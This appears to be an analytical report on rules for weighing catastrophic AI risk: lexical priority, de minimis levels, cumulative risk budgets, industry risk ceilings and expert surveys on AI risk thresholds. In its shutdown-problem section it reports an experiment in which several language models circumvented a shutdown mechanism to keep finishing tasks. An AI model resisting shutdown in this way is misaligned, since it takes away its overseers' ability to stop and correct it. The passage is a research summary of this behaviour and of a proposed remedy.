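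A regulator could rank human extinction on a separate level above a disaster that kills thousands. The regulator would then accept any increase in the chance of the smaller disaster to make extinction even slightly less likely. Putting both on the same level avoids this, but the regulator then has to say how many smaller disasters are as bad as extinction, which brings back part of the problem of assigning a number to catastrophe.

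The same difficulty arises when people have to divide a budget between several dangers. In *Trade-offs and the precautionary principle*, Steel and Bartha (2023) respond to the complaint that precaution gives no guidance about such trade-offs. They extend the lexical model to several catastrophic risks and prove which division of resources is best under different assumptions.

The rule for putting catastrophe first depends on whether more than one catastrophe can matter. In an example about Covid-19 triage, Steel and Bartha suggest that each patient's death might count as a catastrophe. When catastrophes are equally bad and can add up like this, the rule is to minimise their expected number. Other catastrophes, such as human extinction, are *terminal*, meaning that nothing that happens afterwards makes any difference. For these, the rule is to minimise the chance that any of them happens.

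These aims can require different spending. Suppose two independent dangers have probabilities of 50% and 90%, and the budget can reduce either the first to 35% or the second to 80%.

| Spending | Expected number of catastrophes | Chance of avoiding both |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the 50% danger to 35% | 1.25 | 6.5% |
| Reduce the 90% danger to 80% | 1.30 | 10% |

If the catastrophes add up, the money should go to the 50% danger, because that prevents more of them on average. If they are terminal, it should go to the 90% danger. Survival then requires avoiding both, so the chance of survival is the product of the chances of avoiding each, and doubling one of these from 10% to 20% helps more than raising the other from 50% to 65%. For risks as small as those in the release example, minimizing the average number of catastrophes and maximizing the chance of survival almost always lead to the same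 choice, because the chance of both catastrophes happening is negligible.

Steel and Bartha also argue that the lexical model can recommend a balance between preventing disasters and other concerns. Once further spending on prevention stops reducing the risk, the options tie on catastrophic risk and the remaining money can go elsewhere. Spending on schools or hospitals may also reduce the risk indirectly. But if one more dollar of prevention always reduces the risk by some tiny amount and a dollar spent elsewhere doesn't, the whole budget goes to prevention.

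### Comparing options without an absolute threshold

A lexical ranking identifies the least dangerous option available, but it does not set an acceptable level of risk. Suppose a staged release gives defenders early access and helps them repair weaknesses before attackers find them, which reduces the overall risk of staging from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 30,000. If the risk of withholding the system is still 1 in 25,000, the developer should now stage the release under this ranking, even though the system itself may be no safer than before.

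The same reasoning applies at much higher risks. If the chance of catastrophe is 21% when the developer holds back and 20% when it releases, a lexical ranking favours release because holding back is more dangerous, though some people would see release as reckless. This ranking also gives developers a motive to exaggerate what their rivals will do, since a higher estimate of the risk from holding back can justify almost any release.

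If the catastrophe had an infinite cost, all three options would tie. Under a lexical ranking, no benefit can outweigh the catastrophe, but a 1 in 25,000 chance of it is still better than a 1 in 10,000 chance.

In the running example, rejection is the better choice at every score under a lexical ranking if it carries no risk of catastrophe. If rejecting a safe system adds a one-in-10,000 chance of the same catastrophe, the release threshold is −1.31. The threshold under expected utility approaches this same value as the finite cost of a catastrophe grows. A lexical ranking therefore gives the regulator the same result as assigning catastrophe an enormous cost, without requiring a figure for it.

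### Making an AI system accept shutdown

Researchers have also proposed lexical utilities for an AI system's own preferences. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, apply them to the *shutdown problem*, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its job well.

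This is difficult because an agent that maximises expected utility may lose utility by shutting down before it finishes a task. Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave language models a series of tasks and warned them that they would be shut down when they started the next task. Several models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes circumvented the shutdown mechanism to keep working. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which developers usually intend to take priority over users' instructions.

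Benavoli and colleagues first consider an agent that adds the value of its task to the value of being shut down or staying on. If it always prefers to stay on, it has a reason to prevent people from pressing the shutdown button, and if it always prefers to be shut down, it has a reason to make them press it. The agent therefore has to prefer whichever of the two the human has asked for.

Even then, a finite value for obedience isn't enough. If obeying is worth 100 units, a task worth 101 is a reason to disobey. Benavoli and colleagues solve this by giving the shutdown instruction lexical priority over the task, so that no task can be valuable enough to justify evading shutdown. They suggest that system prompts could have the same priority over users' prompts. Their result describes what an agent with these preferences would choose, but doesn't provide a reliable way to train a system to have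 them. They acknowledge that the way these preferences depend on instructions is hard to learn from data about people's preferences.

A lexical ranking suits an agent's choice about shutdown better than a developer's choice about release. The agent can fully satisfy its top priority by obeying, whereas a developer may have no option that removes the risk of catastrophe and has to estimate which option has the least. Ties are also common for the agent, because when nobody has asked it to shut down, many ways of doing its task are equally obedient. It can then choose the most useful one. Two release options will rarely have exactly the same probability of catastrophe, so the developer will rarely get to compare their benefits.

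## Where catastrophe-first rules break down, and the repairs

Under a lexical ranking, any difference in the probability of catastrophe outweighs every benefit, even if the difference is too small to measure. Philosophers have proposed several ways to make the ranking less sensitive, but each creates its own problems.

### A sharp harm threshold

Stefánsson (2024) objects to Bartha and DesRoches's lexical rule in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*. The main example is a government deciding whether to lock down the economy during an epidemic. Suppose the government counts 10,000 patients in intensive care as a catastrophe. All the health advisers predict at most 9,999 without a lockdown, and the government is about to decide that the economic gain from staying open is worth it. Then another adviser, whom everyone considers the least trustworthy, predicts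 10,000. There is some chance that this prediction is right, so under a lexical ranking no economic gain can now justify staying open.

Stefánsson finds this implausible because one more patient makes almost no difference to a whole society. The number might have special importance if hospitals had exactly 9,999 intensive care beds, but even then, the worse outcome only leaves one patient without a bed.

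A regulator who counts an AI-enabled attack as catastrophic if it kills at least 1,000 people has the same problem. The regulator could weigh a model's benefits against a 10% chance of 999 deaths, but could not let any benefit outweigh a one-in-a-billion chance of 1,000 deaths.

### A vague harm threshold

The obvious response is to make the harm threshold vague. Losing one hair never makes someone bald, and perhaps one more patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe. Suppose everyone agrees that 1,000 patients would not be a catastrophe and that 100,000 would be. Stefánsson shows that this leads to a cycle:

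1. Policy 0 results in at most 1,000 patients.
2. Policy 1 results in at most one more patient, and brings enough extra economic gain to make up for it. The government should therefore choose policy 1 over policy 0.
3. Each later policy adds one more patient and enough extra gain to make up for that patient, so the government should choose it over the one before.
4. Policy 99,000 results in up to 100,000 patients, which is clearly a catastrophe. The government should therefore choose policy 0 over policy 99,000, whatever the total gain.

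This is an awkward result for Bartha and DesRoches, who proposed lexical utilities partly to answer the charge that the precautionary principle is incoherent.

The government could try to avoid the cycle by accepting that, somewhere in the middle, it is unclear whether the next policy is better. If it may choose either policy in the unclear cases, it can still go round the cycle. If it may choose neither, it has no permissible choice when those are the only two options, which Stefánsson calls paralysis. The trilemma is that a lexical rule must accept an extreme jump at a sharp threshold, a cycle of choices, or paralysis.

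### The Large Hadron Collider

Extreme jumps can also come from sources other than the harm threshold. In 2008, before the physics laboratory CERN first ran the Large Hadron Collider, critics feared that it might create a black hole and end humanity. Some sued to stop it, but the courts dismissed their claims. CERN's own safety review found no danger, because nature had already produced the same kinds of collision many times.

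Stefánsson thinks CERN was right to go ahead with its experiment, even though no one could be 100% certain that the critics were wrong. The arguments of Otto Rössler, a biochemistry professor and vocal critic, should have made a disaster seem at least very slightly more likely. If cancelling the experiment carried no risk, a lexical ranking would have required CERN to cancel it, whatever its benefits.

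Cancelling might also have carried some risk of extinction, as almost any choice does. But CERN would then have had to choose the option with the lower risk, even if the difference was far too small to estimate.

This example works wherever the harm threshold lies, since extinction is catastrophic by any standard. But it depends on Stefánsson's assumption, following Broome, that extinction is only finitely bad. A tiny increase in its probability then makes an option only slightly worse, so it seems strange that no benefit could make up for the increase. Someone who thinks extinction is infinitely bad won't find that strange, but they would have to cancel the experiment because a single professor dissented.

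### Near-ties and slack

The same sensitivity means that benefits almost never affect the choice, because exact ties in risk are rare. Suppose a developer in the running example can release only one of two systems. The first scores −1 and has about a 1 in 5,400 chance of being harmful, and the second scores −1.01 and has about a 1 in 5,500 chance. The developer has to choose the second, even if the first would cure a major disease and the second would only sort email.

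Computer scientists who work with lexical rankings often avoid this problem by adding *slack*, which lets them treat nearly equal options as equal. *Lexicographically Ordered Multi-Objective Clustering* (Galhotra, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) defines slack as the fraction by which the top-priority objective may fall short of its best value so that lower priorities can improve. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version that allows a fixed shortfall instead.

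Slack makes benefits relevant again, but it can also produce cycles. In the earlier release example, the risk of catastrophe was 10 in 100,000 for immediate release, 5 in 100,000 for staged release and 4 in 100,000 for holding the system back. Suppose the developer compares two options at a time and ignores differences of up to 5 in 100,000:

| Comparison | Difference in risk | Choice |
|---|---|---|
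| Hold or stage | 1 in 100,000 | Stage, for its greater benefit |
| Stage or release now | 5 in 100,000 | Release now, for its greater benefit |
| Hold or release now | 6 in 100,000 | Hold, for its lower risk |

Whichever option the developer chooses, it would prefer one of the others.

The developer can avoid the cycle by measuring slack from the safest available option, as both papers do. Holding has the lowest risk, at 4 in 100,000, so any risk up to 9 in 100,000 is close enough. Immediate release exceeds that limit, so the developer chooses a staged release. If a contract then rules out holding, staged release becomes the safest option, the limit rises to 10 in 100,000, and the developer releases immediately. Losing an option it wasn't going to choose has led it to switch to a riskier one.

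Slack can also let risk build up. If a developer compares each new model with the previous one and ignores increases of up to 5 in 100,000, it could add a risk of 1 in 1,000 over 20 models without counting any of them as more dangerous than the last.

### Ignoring very small risks

A de minimis level avoids these cycles because it doesn't depend on the other options. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, motivates it with the example of driving to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend's headache. Many people think preventing a death matters more than preventing any number of headaches. But a strict lexical ranking would forbid the drive, because it carries a tiny chance of killing someone.

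Smith suggests that headaches matter once people have taken appropriate precautions against loss of life, even if a very small risk of death remains. We remove every outcome whose probability is below the de minimis level, scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and then use the lexical ranking as before. Smith claims only that people are permitted to ignore these small risks.

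This would make release possible in the running example even when rejection carries no risk. With a de minimis level of 1 in 10,000, the release threshold is −1.31, the same as for a risk limit of that size. But there is still a jump at the threshold, because a trivial benefit is enough to justify releasing a system that scores −1.32 and no benefit could justify releasing one that scores −1.30.

The same thing can happen with the collider. Suppose CERN's estimate of the risk is just below its de minimis level, and then a second professor agrees with Rössler. If this moves the estimate just above that level, CERN has to cancel the experiment.

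Making the level vague brings back the cycle. Stefánsson imagines God offering a government a higher GDP in return for a negligible chance of human extinction, then a still higher GDP for a slightly larger chance, and so on. If no single step turns a negligible risk into a serious one, the government should prefer each offer to the one before. Eventually the risk is so large that the government should prefer the first offer. An AI developer could face a similar series if each new model is a little more useful and a little more dangerous than the last.

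Ignoring a risk completely also removes any reason to reduce it. A developer would be indifferent between two systems that are identical except that one carries a de minimis risk of catastrophe. Stefánsson mentions a possible exception for such cases, but it doesn't cover a safeguard that costs a dollar, because the options then also differ in cost.

### How to count the outcomes

A de minimis level also depends on how you divide up the possible outcomes. Smith imagines a pile of 10 million identical pills, one of which is poisoned while the rest cure headaches. If the de minimis level is 1 in 5 million, you may give your friend a random pill, because the chance of poisoning them is 1 in 10 million.

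Now suppose ten of the pills are poisoned. The chance of poisoning your friend is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. But the chance of picking any particular poisoned pill is 1 in 10 million, so someone who counts each pill as a separate outcome could ignore all ten. Similarly, if a model could cause a catastrophe in 20 ways, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000, a developer with a de minimis level of 1 in 10,000 could ignore every one, even though the total risk is about 1 in 1,000.

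Grouping outcomes that are equally bad doesn't solve the problem. If each poisoned pill would kill one person, the ten pills would count as a single outcome, which is too likely to ignore. But if the first pill would kill one person, the second two people, the third three, and so on, they would count as ten separate outcomes, each unlikely enough to ignore. You could then hand over a pill even though more lives are at stake. Dividing outcomes as finely as possible doesn't work either, because each of the 10 million pills, including the harmless ones, would then be unlikely enough to ignore, leaving nothing to base a decision on.

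Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, defends lexical priorities with a relative version of the de minimis level. Under this version, we can ignore an outcome if its probability is small enough relative to that of the same action's most likely outcome. The most likely outcome can never fall below this level, so we always have at least one outcome on which to base a decision.

How we divide the outcomes still matters, though. Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe and otherwise succeeds. Catastrophe is then about one ten-thousandth as likely as success, so a developer might ignore it. But if an analyst divides success into 1,000 equally likely varieties, catastrophe is about a tenth as likely as each, and the developer has to consider it. The relative version also keeps a sharp cutoff, so a slight change in the evidence can still reverse the decision.

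### Smith's two kinds of risk

Smith proposes that we decide which outcomes we can ignore by how abnormal they are, instead of how improbable. An outcome is abnormal to the extent that it would need a special explanation. If a sober driver in a well-maintained car has a fatal accident on a short trip, we expect to find a reason, such as brake failure. If someone picks a pill at random and it is poisoned, no special explanation is needed, since they had to pick some pill. Smith calls this second kind of risk *normic*. In the full framework, we use normic risk to determine which outcomes we can ignore, weight the others by their ordinary probabilities, and compare the results with a lexical ranking.

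This framework lets us make the drive but not hand over the pill, even if only one pill in a billion is poisoned. It also prevents people from ignoring a risk by dividing it up. When we divide an outcome into parts, at least one part is exactly as normal as the whole, so we can't ignore every part unless we could already ignore the whole. Dividing outcomes further can still change the results at first, but Smith proves that the results eventually stabilize.

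Under the normic account, someone could be entitled to ignore a large probability of catastrophe, because an outcome can be abnormal and still quite likely. Smith finds this troubling and suggests a stricter cutoff when the stakes are high. *Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* objects more generally. It examines how well different accounts of risk handle uncertainty and change, which are part of most decisions, and concludes that the normic account is unacceptable in any theory of how people should decide.

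For a release decision, the framework may be either too strict or too hard to apply. In the running example, a harmful system that gets a very low score is like a poisoned pill, because random variation in the scores can explain it. A regulator could then never ignore the risk, and would reject every system if rejection carried no risk. The framework is less strict if a catastrophe could happen only after several well-tested safeguards failed, since that would need a special explanation. But developers have little experience of what is normal for a new kind of model.

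### When separate releases add up

Rules that allow some risk also have trouble with repeated decisions. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this problem in 2006 for moral theories that absolutely forbid certain actions, such as punishing an innocent person. Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) extends it to lexical rankings in general.

Huemer asks how a theory that forbids a kind of action should apply to an action that only *might* be of that kind. If the theory rules out the action at any probability above zero, it rules out almost everything. If it rules out only actions certain to be of the forbidden kind, it hardly ever applies, because almost nothing is certain. A probability limit in between avoids both results, but then two actions can each be acceptable when doing both is not.

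Suppose a regulator allows any release whose risk of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000. A thousand releases, each with an independent risk of 1 in 100,000, would all pass. Together they carry about a 1% risk, roughly 100 times the limit. If someone proposed all 1,000 as a single project, the regulator would have to reject it.

Huemer considers this paradoxical. If each of two actions is fine whether or not you do the other, it should be fine to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases where the actions affect each other, such as when cutting either of two wires would defuse a bomb but cutting both would set it off. The releases in the example don't affect each other in this way.

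The 1% figure depends on the risks being independent. If all 1,000 systems were copies of one model and could fail only through the same hidden flaw, the total risk could be as low as 1 in 100,000.

A lexical ranking with no de minimis level avoids the paradox because it never treats a risk as acceptable in itself. Lee-Stronach (2018) reports in *Morality Under Risk* that Jackson and Smith were criticising theories that forbid an action because of what it is, not because of how it compares with the alternatives. A strict lexical ranking does compare them. If rejection carries no risk, the ranking rules out each of the 1,000 releases as well as the whole series, which is consistent but extremely demanding. Adding a de minimis level to make the ranking less demanding brings the paradox back.

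### A cumulative budget

A natural solution is to limit the total risk across all releases instead of the risk from each one. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, a developer could make ten of these releases but not an eleventh.

Huemer uses criminal trials to argue against limiting total risk. Suppose we set a limit on the risk of punishing an innocent person, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of that limit. Over millions of trials, the total risk would still almost certainly far exceed the limit, so enforcing it would rule out almost any justice system in a large society.

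It is also unclear whose actions should count. If everyone's actions count, each conviction makes the next one harder to justify, even in a different court. If people count only their own actions, two members of the same jury might need different standards of proof because one has served on more juries.

AI regulators would have similar difficulties. If all developers share one budget, those who release first can use it up, and a later developer has to hold back a system that is no more dangerous than theirs. If each developer has its own budget, the total risk grows with the number of developers, and a company could get a second budget by setting up a subsidiary.

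A shared budget could also be very strict. If a regulator divides a total risk of 1 in 10,000 equally among 1,000 releases, each release can carry at most a 1 in 10 million risk. In the running example, the release threshold falls from −1.31 to −4.76, and the share of safe systems that the regulator can release falls from about one in ten to one in a million. Renewing the budget every year would help, but a risk of 1 in 10,000 every year adds up to about 1% over a century.

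The comparison with criminal trials is weaker for human extinction. A society can have good reason to keep its courts while accepting that they will sometimes convict innocent people. Extinction can happen only once, so the important risk is the combined chance of it across all releases, which a cumulative budget limits. The difficulties over who shares the budget are good reasons to design it carefully, but they don't make the total risk less important.

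Huemer also considers limiting the risk to each person instead of the total. Under a 10% limit, a soldier would be allowed to end a war by destroying one of ten large cities chosen at random. A million innocent people would certainly die, but nobody would face more than a 10% risk. The same soldier would not be allowed to shoot one person who had a 10.1% chance of being innocent. A per-person limit can therefore allow far too much in smaller disasters, though for extinction it is equivalent to a limit on the total, because everyone dies together.

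Huemer concludes that the simplest solution is to give up lexical priority. If avoiding a harm has a finite weight, we can multiply that weight by the probability of the harm, and risks from separate actions add up without paradox. But this returns us to expected utility, which requires someone to choose the weight.

### Replies from the defenders

One reply to Stefánsson is that some catastrophes, such as human extinction, either happen or don't, whereas the difference between 9,999 and 10,000 patients needing intensive care is a matter of degree. Stefánsson accepts this for the sake of argument, but notes that extinction might also be a matter of degree if what counts is how many people ever live. The reply removes the problem with the harm threshold but not the one with the collider, because the *probability* of extinction is still a matter of degree.

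Defenders can also accept the extreme results. Stefánsson acknowledges that if the model fits how people use the precautionary principle, as Bartha and DesRoches intended, the trilemma may be a feature of the principle itself, in which case the model should include it. Anyone who already doubts the principle would then have another reason to reject it.

The strongest defence is practical. Steel and Bartha argue that a lexical model can be a good enough approximation even if it isn't quite right in theory, and that it will probably work better than a model that requires precise probabilities. They add that every model leaves out some unlikely events for simplicity, so a standard expected utility calculation also has an implicit de minimis level.

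Stefánsson largely concedes this point. He finds it very hard to believe that catastrophe truly has absolute priority, but he accepts that someone who uses the lexical rule might do better than someone who tries to maximise expected utility, even in some extremely important decisions. He also admits that his examples are unrealistic. Governments don't get forecasts accurate to a single patient, and they rarely have a long series of policies that differ by one patient each.

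This defence works best when the risks are far apart. When they are close, the lexical rule needs more precision than expected utility does. The systems that scored −1 and −1.01 differ in risk by less than four in a million. If a false release is 1,000 times as bad as a false rejection, that difference is worth less than half a percent of the benefit of a safe release. A regulator maximising expected utility could usually ignore it, but one using the lexical rule would have to base the whole decision on it.

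## Setting a ceiling on the probability of catastrophe

A regulator can set a fixed ceiling on the probability of catastrophe if there is no agreed cost for one and the regulator doesn't want a difference of four in a million in that probability to settle the choice. The regulator rules out every option above the ceiling, then picks the most beneficial one left. Safety regulators in other industries have worked this way for decades, though mostly with accidents far smaller than the ones people fear from AI.

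### The Neyman-Pearson test

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out how to design a test when one error matters more than the other. You fix the highest acceptable rate for the worse error, then make the other error as rare as you can. They proved that the best rule is to compare the likelihood ratio with a cutoff. In the running example the likelihood ratio rises with the score, so this rule amounts to a single release threshold on the score.

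Suppose the regulator will release at most 1% of harmful systems. Harmful systems score 2 on average, and 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below its mean, so the regulator releases only systems that score below 2 − 2.33 = −0.33. This rejects about 63% of safe systems. No other rule based on these scores can release more safe systems without releasing more than 1% of harmful ones.

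This calculation doesn't use the share of candidates that are harmful or any estimate of how bad each kind of error is. But every threshold implies a judgment about how bad one error is relative to the other. If one candidate in a hundred is harmful, −0.33 is the threshold someone would choose if they considered a false release about 1,400 times as bad as a false rejection.

A better test would let the regulator keep the 1% cap and reject far fewer safe systems, only about 5% if the test's discriminability were 4 instead of 2. The regulator could meet the cap even with a test whose scores carried no information, by releasing 1% of candidates at random. Only 1% of harmful systems would get through, but each released system would be as likely to be harmful as it was before the test.

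A regulator can also easily cap the wrong error. Scientists usually limit type I errors to 5%, and when "safe" is the null hypothesis, a type I error means rejecting a safe system. In the running example, that limit gives a threshold of 1.64, at which 36% of harmful systems are released. A regulator who wants to limit false releases has to make "harmful" the null hypothesis and require the developer to disprove it.

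### From an error rate to a probability of catastrophe

Although 1% of harmful systems get through, a released system has much less than a 1% chance of being harmful. Of 10,000 candidates, 100 are harmful, and one of those is released along with about 3,700 safe systems. The average released system has about a 1 in 3,700 chance of being harmful, and a system that scores exactly −0.33 has about a 1 in 1,400 chance.

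These probabilities depend on how common harmful systems are. If one candidate in ten were harmful, the threshold would stay at −0.33, but a system at the threshold would have a 1 in 130 chance of being harmful. A regulator who looked only at the test's error rate wouldn't notice the difference.

The alternative is to cap the probability of catastrophe itself. Operations researchers call this a *chance constraint*. It works with any number of options, including partial releases, but someone has to estimate how common harmful systems are. They also have to decide which probability the ceiling applies to. A ceiling of "1 in 10,000" could mean at least three things in the running example:

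| What must not exceed 1 in 10,000 | Release threshold | Safe systems rejected | Harmful systems released |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance that a new candidate is harmful and gets released | −0.33 | 63% | 1 in 100 |
| The average chance of harm among released systems | −0.91 | 82% | 1 in 560 |
| The chance of harm for each released system | −1.31 | 90% | 1 in 2,100 |

The first row gives the same threshold as the Neyman-Pearson test, because 1% of 1% is 1 in 10,000. For a decision about one particular system, only the last row makes much sense. The regulator knows that system's score, and the low scores of other candidates are no reason to accept a higher risk from this one.

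### Ceilings in aviation, nuclear power and British safety law

Official ceilings use several units. Ziosi and colleagues take the figures for aviation and British nuclear plants from regulators' documents. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post compiling such limits, lists those for electronics and air pollution. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) use the others.

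| Field | What the figure limits | Ceiling or goal |
|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | A failure condition that would prevent safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| Nuclear power, UK | Death | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year |
| Nuclear power, US | Severe damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| British safety regulation, public | Death of an individual | 1 in 10,000 per person per year |
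| British safety regulation, workers | Death of an individual | 1 in 1,000 per person per year |
| Safety electronics, strictest level | Dangerous failure in continuous use | 1 in 100 million per hour |
| US air pollution rules | Cancer in someone living near a plant | 1 in 10,000 per lifetime |

The units of a ceiling matter as much as the number. For a machine that runs all year, a limit of 1 in 100 million per hour is nearly equal to 1 in 10,000 per year, though it sounds far stricter, because a year has 8,760 hours.

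Aviation authorities derived their figure from the accident record. Serious accidents were happening about once per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. The authorities therefore set a target of one per ten million flight hours for all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the target equally among them, which gives one per billion flight hours for each.

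A plain ceiling, like a de minimis level, gives developers no reason to reduce a risk that is already below it. British regulators address this with two limits. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever the benefit, except in extraordinary circumstances. A risk below the lower limit, 1 in a million per person per year, is broadly acceptable. Whoever creates a risk between the limits must make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding every safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

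Regulators can set the upper limit on probability without pricing the harm, but they need a price to apply the ALARP band. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and cuts the annual risk of a catastrophe from 9 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000. It pays for itself if the catastrophe would cost at least $125 billion. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than ten times the benefit, the developer has to buy it if the catastrophe would cost at least $12.5 billion. So the regulators only have to agree on a minimum cost for the harm, which is much easier than agreeing on a maximum.

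### Risk thresholds for AI

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argued for applying such ceilings to AI in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). Their "risk threshold" is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. A company that sets one in advance will find it harder to talk itself into accepting whatever risk its tests later reveal. It can also divide safety spending consistently between dangers, and it doesn't commit itself to particular safeguards before anyone knows which work.

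Their main worry is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. They therefore want risk thresholds to inform release decisions without determining them, and mostly in an indirect way:

1. Set the risk threshold.
2. Map the paths by which a model could lead to the harm.
3. Use that map to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the threshold, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.
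4. Test the model for that ability.

For example, suppose five groups a year try to make a biological weapon, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, and the regulator will accept an added risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. A model that raised each group's chance to three in a million would add exactly that much risk. The company would then test whether its model can triple a group's chance of success, which is still hard but easier than estimating the probability of a catastrophe from scratch each time. The result still depends on the original guesses about the number of groups and their chances.

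*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), from a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, relies even less on probabilities. It recommends thresholds based on abilities and outcomes for eight kinds of risk, from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and job losses. A model crosses the threshold for weapons of mass destruction if it is "substantially more useful" for malicious use than the internet, scientific literature and technical manuals. The paper calls for governments and developers to add explicit risk tolerances and likelihoods later.

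Raman and colleagues add safety margins to allow for weak evidence. They say developers should stop at a "substantial" increase in risk, before it becomes severe. For models with openly available weights, which a developer can't take back, they suggest a threshold halfway to the ability of a human expert. They say some thresholds should apply as if the model had no guardrails, since users can get around nearly all of them. They also mention comparing the threshold with the upper end of a confidence interval instead of the average. If a model improves attackers' performance by an average of 5 points in a study, with an interval from 1 to 9, the average is below a threshold of 8 but the upper end is above it. Under the stricter test, the developer would then need a larger study.

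Raman and colleagues call intolerable risks "absolute" and see no benefit that could justify them, but they let regulators weigh benefits against substantial risks that fall short of intolerable. This works like a probability ceiling but sets no numeric probability, which leaves it vague. They want thresholds specific enough for different evaluators to reach the same verdict, yet they define "substantial" only as more than detectable, and two careful evaluators could easily disagree about which risks meet that definition.

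### Ceilings for human extinction

Proposals to cap extinction risk go back at least to *Taking control* (2023), which would require developers of powerful AI to present evidence to an international body that the risk stays below an acceptable threshold. In an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell started from an acceptable nuclear meltdown risk of one in ten million per year. He argued that because extinction is much worse, its ceiling should be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Shortform's summary of another interview gives one in 100 million as an annual limit.

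Russell concluded that current AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". That range corresponds to a risk of about 0.1% a year, such as a 10% risk spread over a century. If a single release carried the whole 10% risk, it would be 10 million to 100 million times too dangerous.

Both steps of Russell's argument are open to question. His starting figure for a meltdown is 1,000 times stricter than the US goal for severe core damage. If we start from the US figure and keep the same ratio between a meltdown and extinction, the ceiling for extinction is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million per year. But the ratio looks too small, because a meltdown usually kills few people and extinction kills everyone. The HSE treats a single accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is more likely than 1 in 5,000 per year. Lowering that limit in proportion to the number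 of deaths gives about 1 in 800 billion per year for the death of 8 billion people. The HSE never intended its limit to be used this way, but the calculation shows that two reasonable-looking analogies can give very different ceilings.

Prominent people in AI put the risk far above all of these figures. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Axios there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction. Even a 10% risk spread evenly over a century is about 100 times the loosest ceiling in the previous paragraph. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* criticizes many people for being comfortable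 with odds of extinction far higher than the limits that protect individual lives.

### The Oxford survey on thresholds

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of expert opinion on these questions, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, published by Oxford University's AI governance initiative. In September and October 2024 they invited 379 experts from government, business, universities and civil society, and 166 took part. Each could rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A separate public consultation drew 45 people, who cited Koessler's paper more often than any other resource.

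Respondents clearly opposed leaving the choice of thresholds to companies:

| Who should set thresholds? | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| Companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels that also include academia, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

They supported almost exactly the British system, with a line above which risk is unacceptable (1.25), a lower line below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91), and the ALARP rule in between (0.90). They also wanted separate thresholds for different kinds of harm (1.22). NDTV reported that Russell similarly appealed to governments to set acceptable levels "for each type of consequence".

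The experts were much less sure how strictly to apply a threshold. They agreed that risk thresholds should inform decisions about deployment (1.22) and that a company that exceeds one should examine the system further before deploying it (1.49). But on whether exceeding the threshold should automatically block deployment, the average was 0.00, mainly because the experts distrusted current risk estimates. This leaves open what a company should do if further examination doesn't bring the estimate down. If the company can deploy anyway, the threshold only requires it to review the system again and doesn't limit the risk it can take.

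Schuett and colleagues didn't ask participants whether thresholds are a good idea, so the survey can't establish that they are. The researchers acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are a good idea, and some participants doubted this in their written comments. Schuett also co-wrote the case for risk thresholds. The results are better evidence about who should set a threshold than about whether to have one.

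### Are the figures arbitrary?

Aviation's ceiling came from a long accident record, and AI has no comparable record of catastrophes. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds the same gap in more ordinary uses, such as emergency response and triage, where AI now makes decisions that people used to make by instinct and society has never agreed on an acceptable failure rate. It proposes that the public, not engineers or companies, choose the rate through structured deliberation, and that engineers then test systems against it.

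The Oxford respondents gave mild and nearly equal support to three ways of justifying a figure for the ceiling: expert opinion (0.63), thresholds from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral (−0.02) about a fourth, which infers acceptable risk from the risks people accept in everyday life. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr used that method in 1969 and estimated that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose than from those imposed on them. If Starr was right, the risks people take when they drive or ski are weak evidence of the risk they would accept from an AI system that someone else releases.

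The choice of ceiling can greatly affect how many safe systems are rejected. In the running example, a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 for each released system rejects 56% of safe systems, and a ceiling of 1 in 100,000 rejects 99.3%. Applying Russell's looser figure to each release would reject all but about one safe system in 600 million. To release half of the safe systems under that ceiling, the regulator would need a test with a discriminability of at least 5.3.

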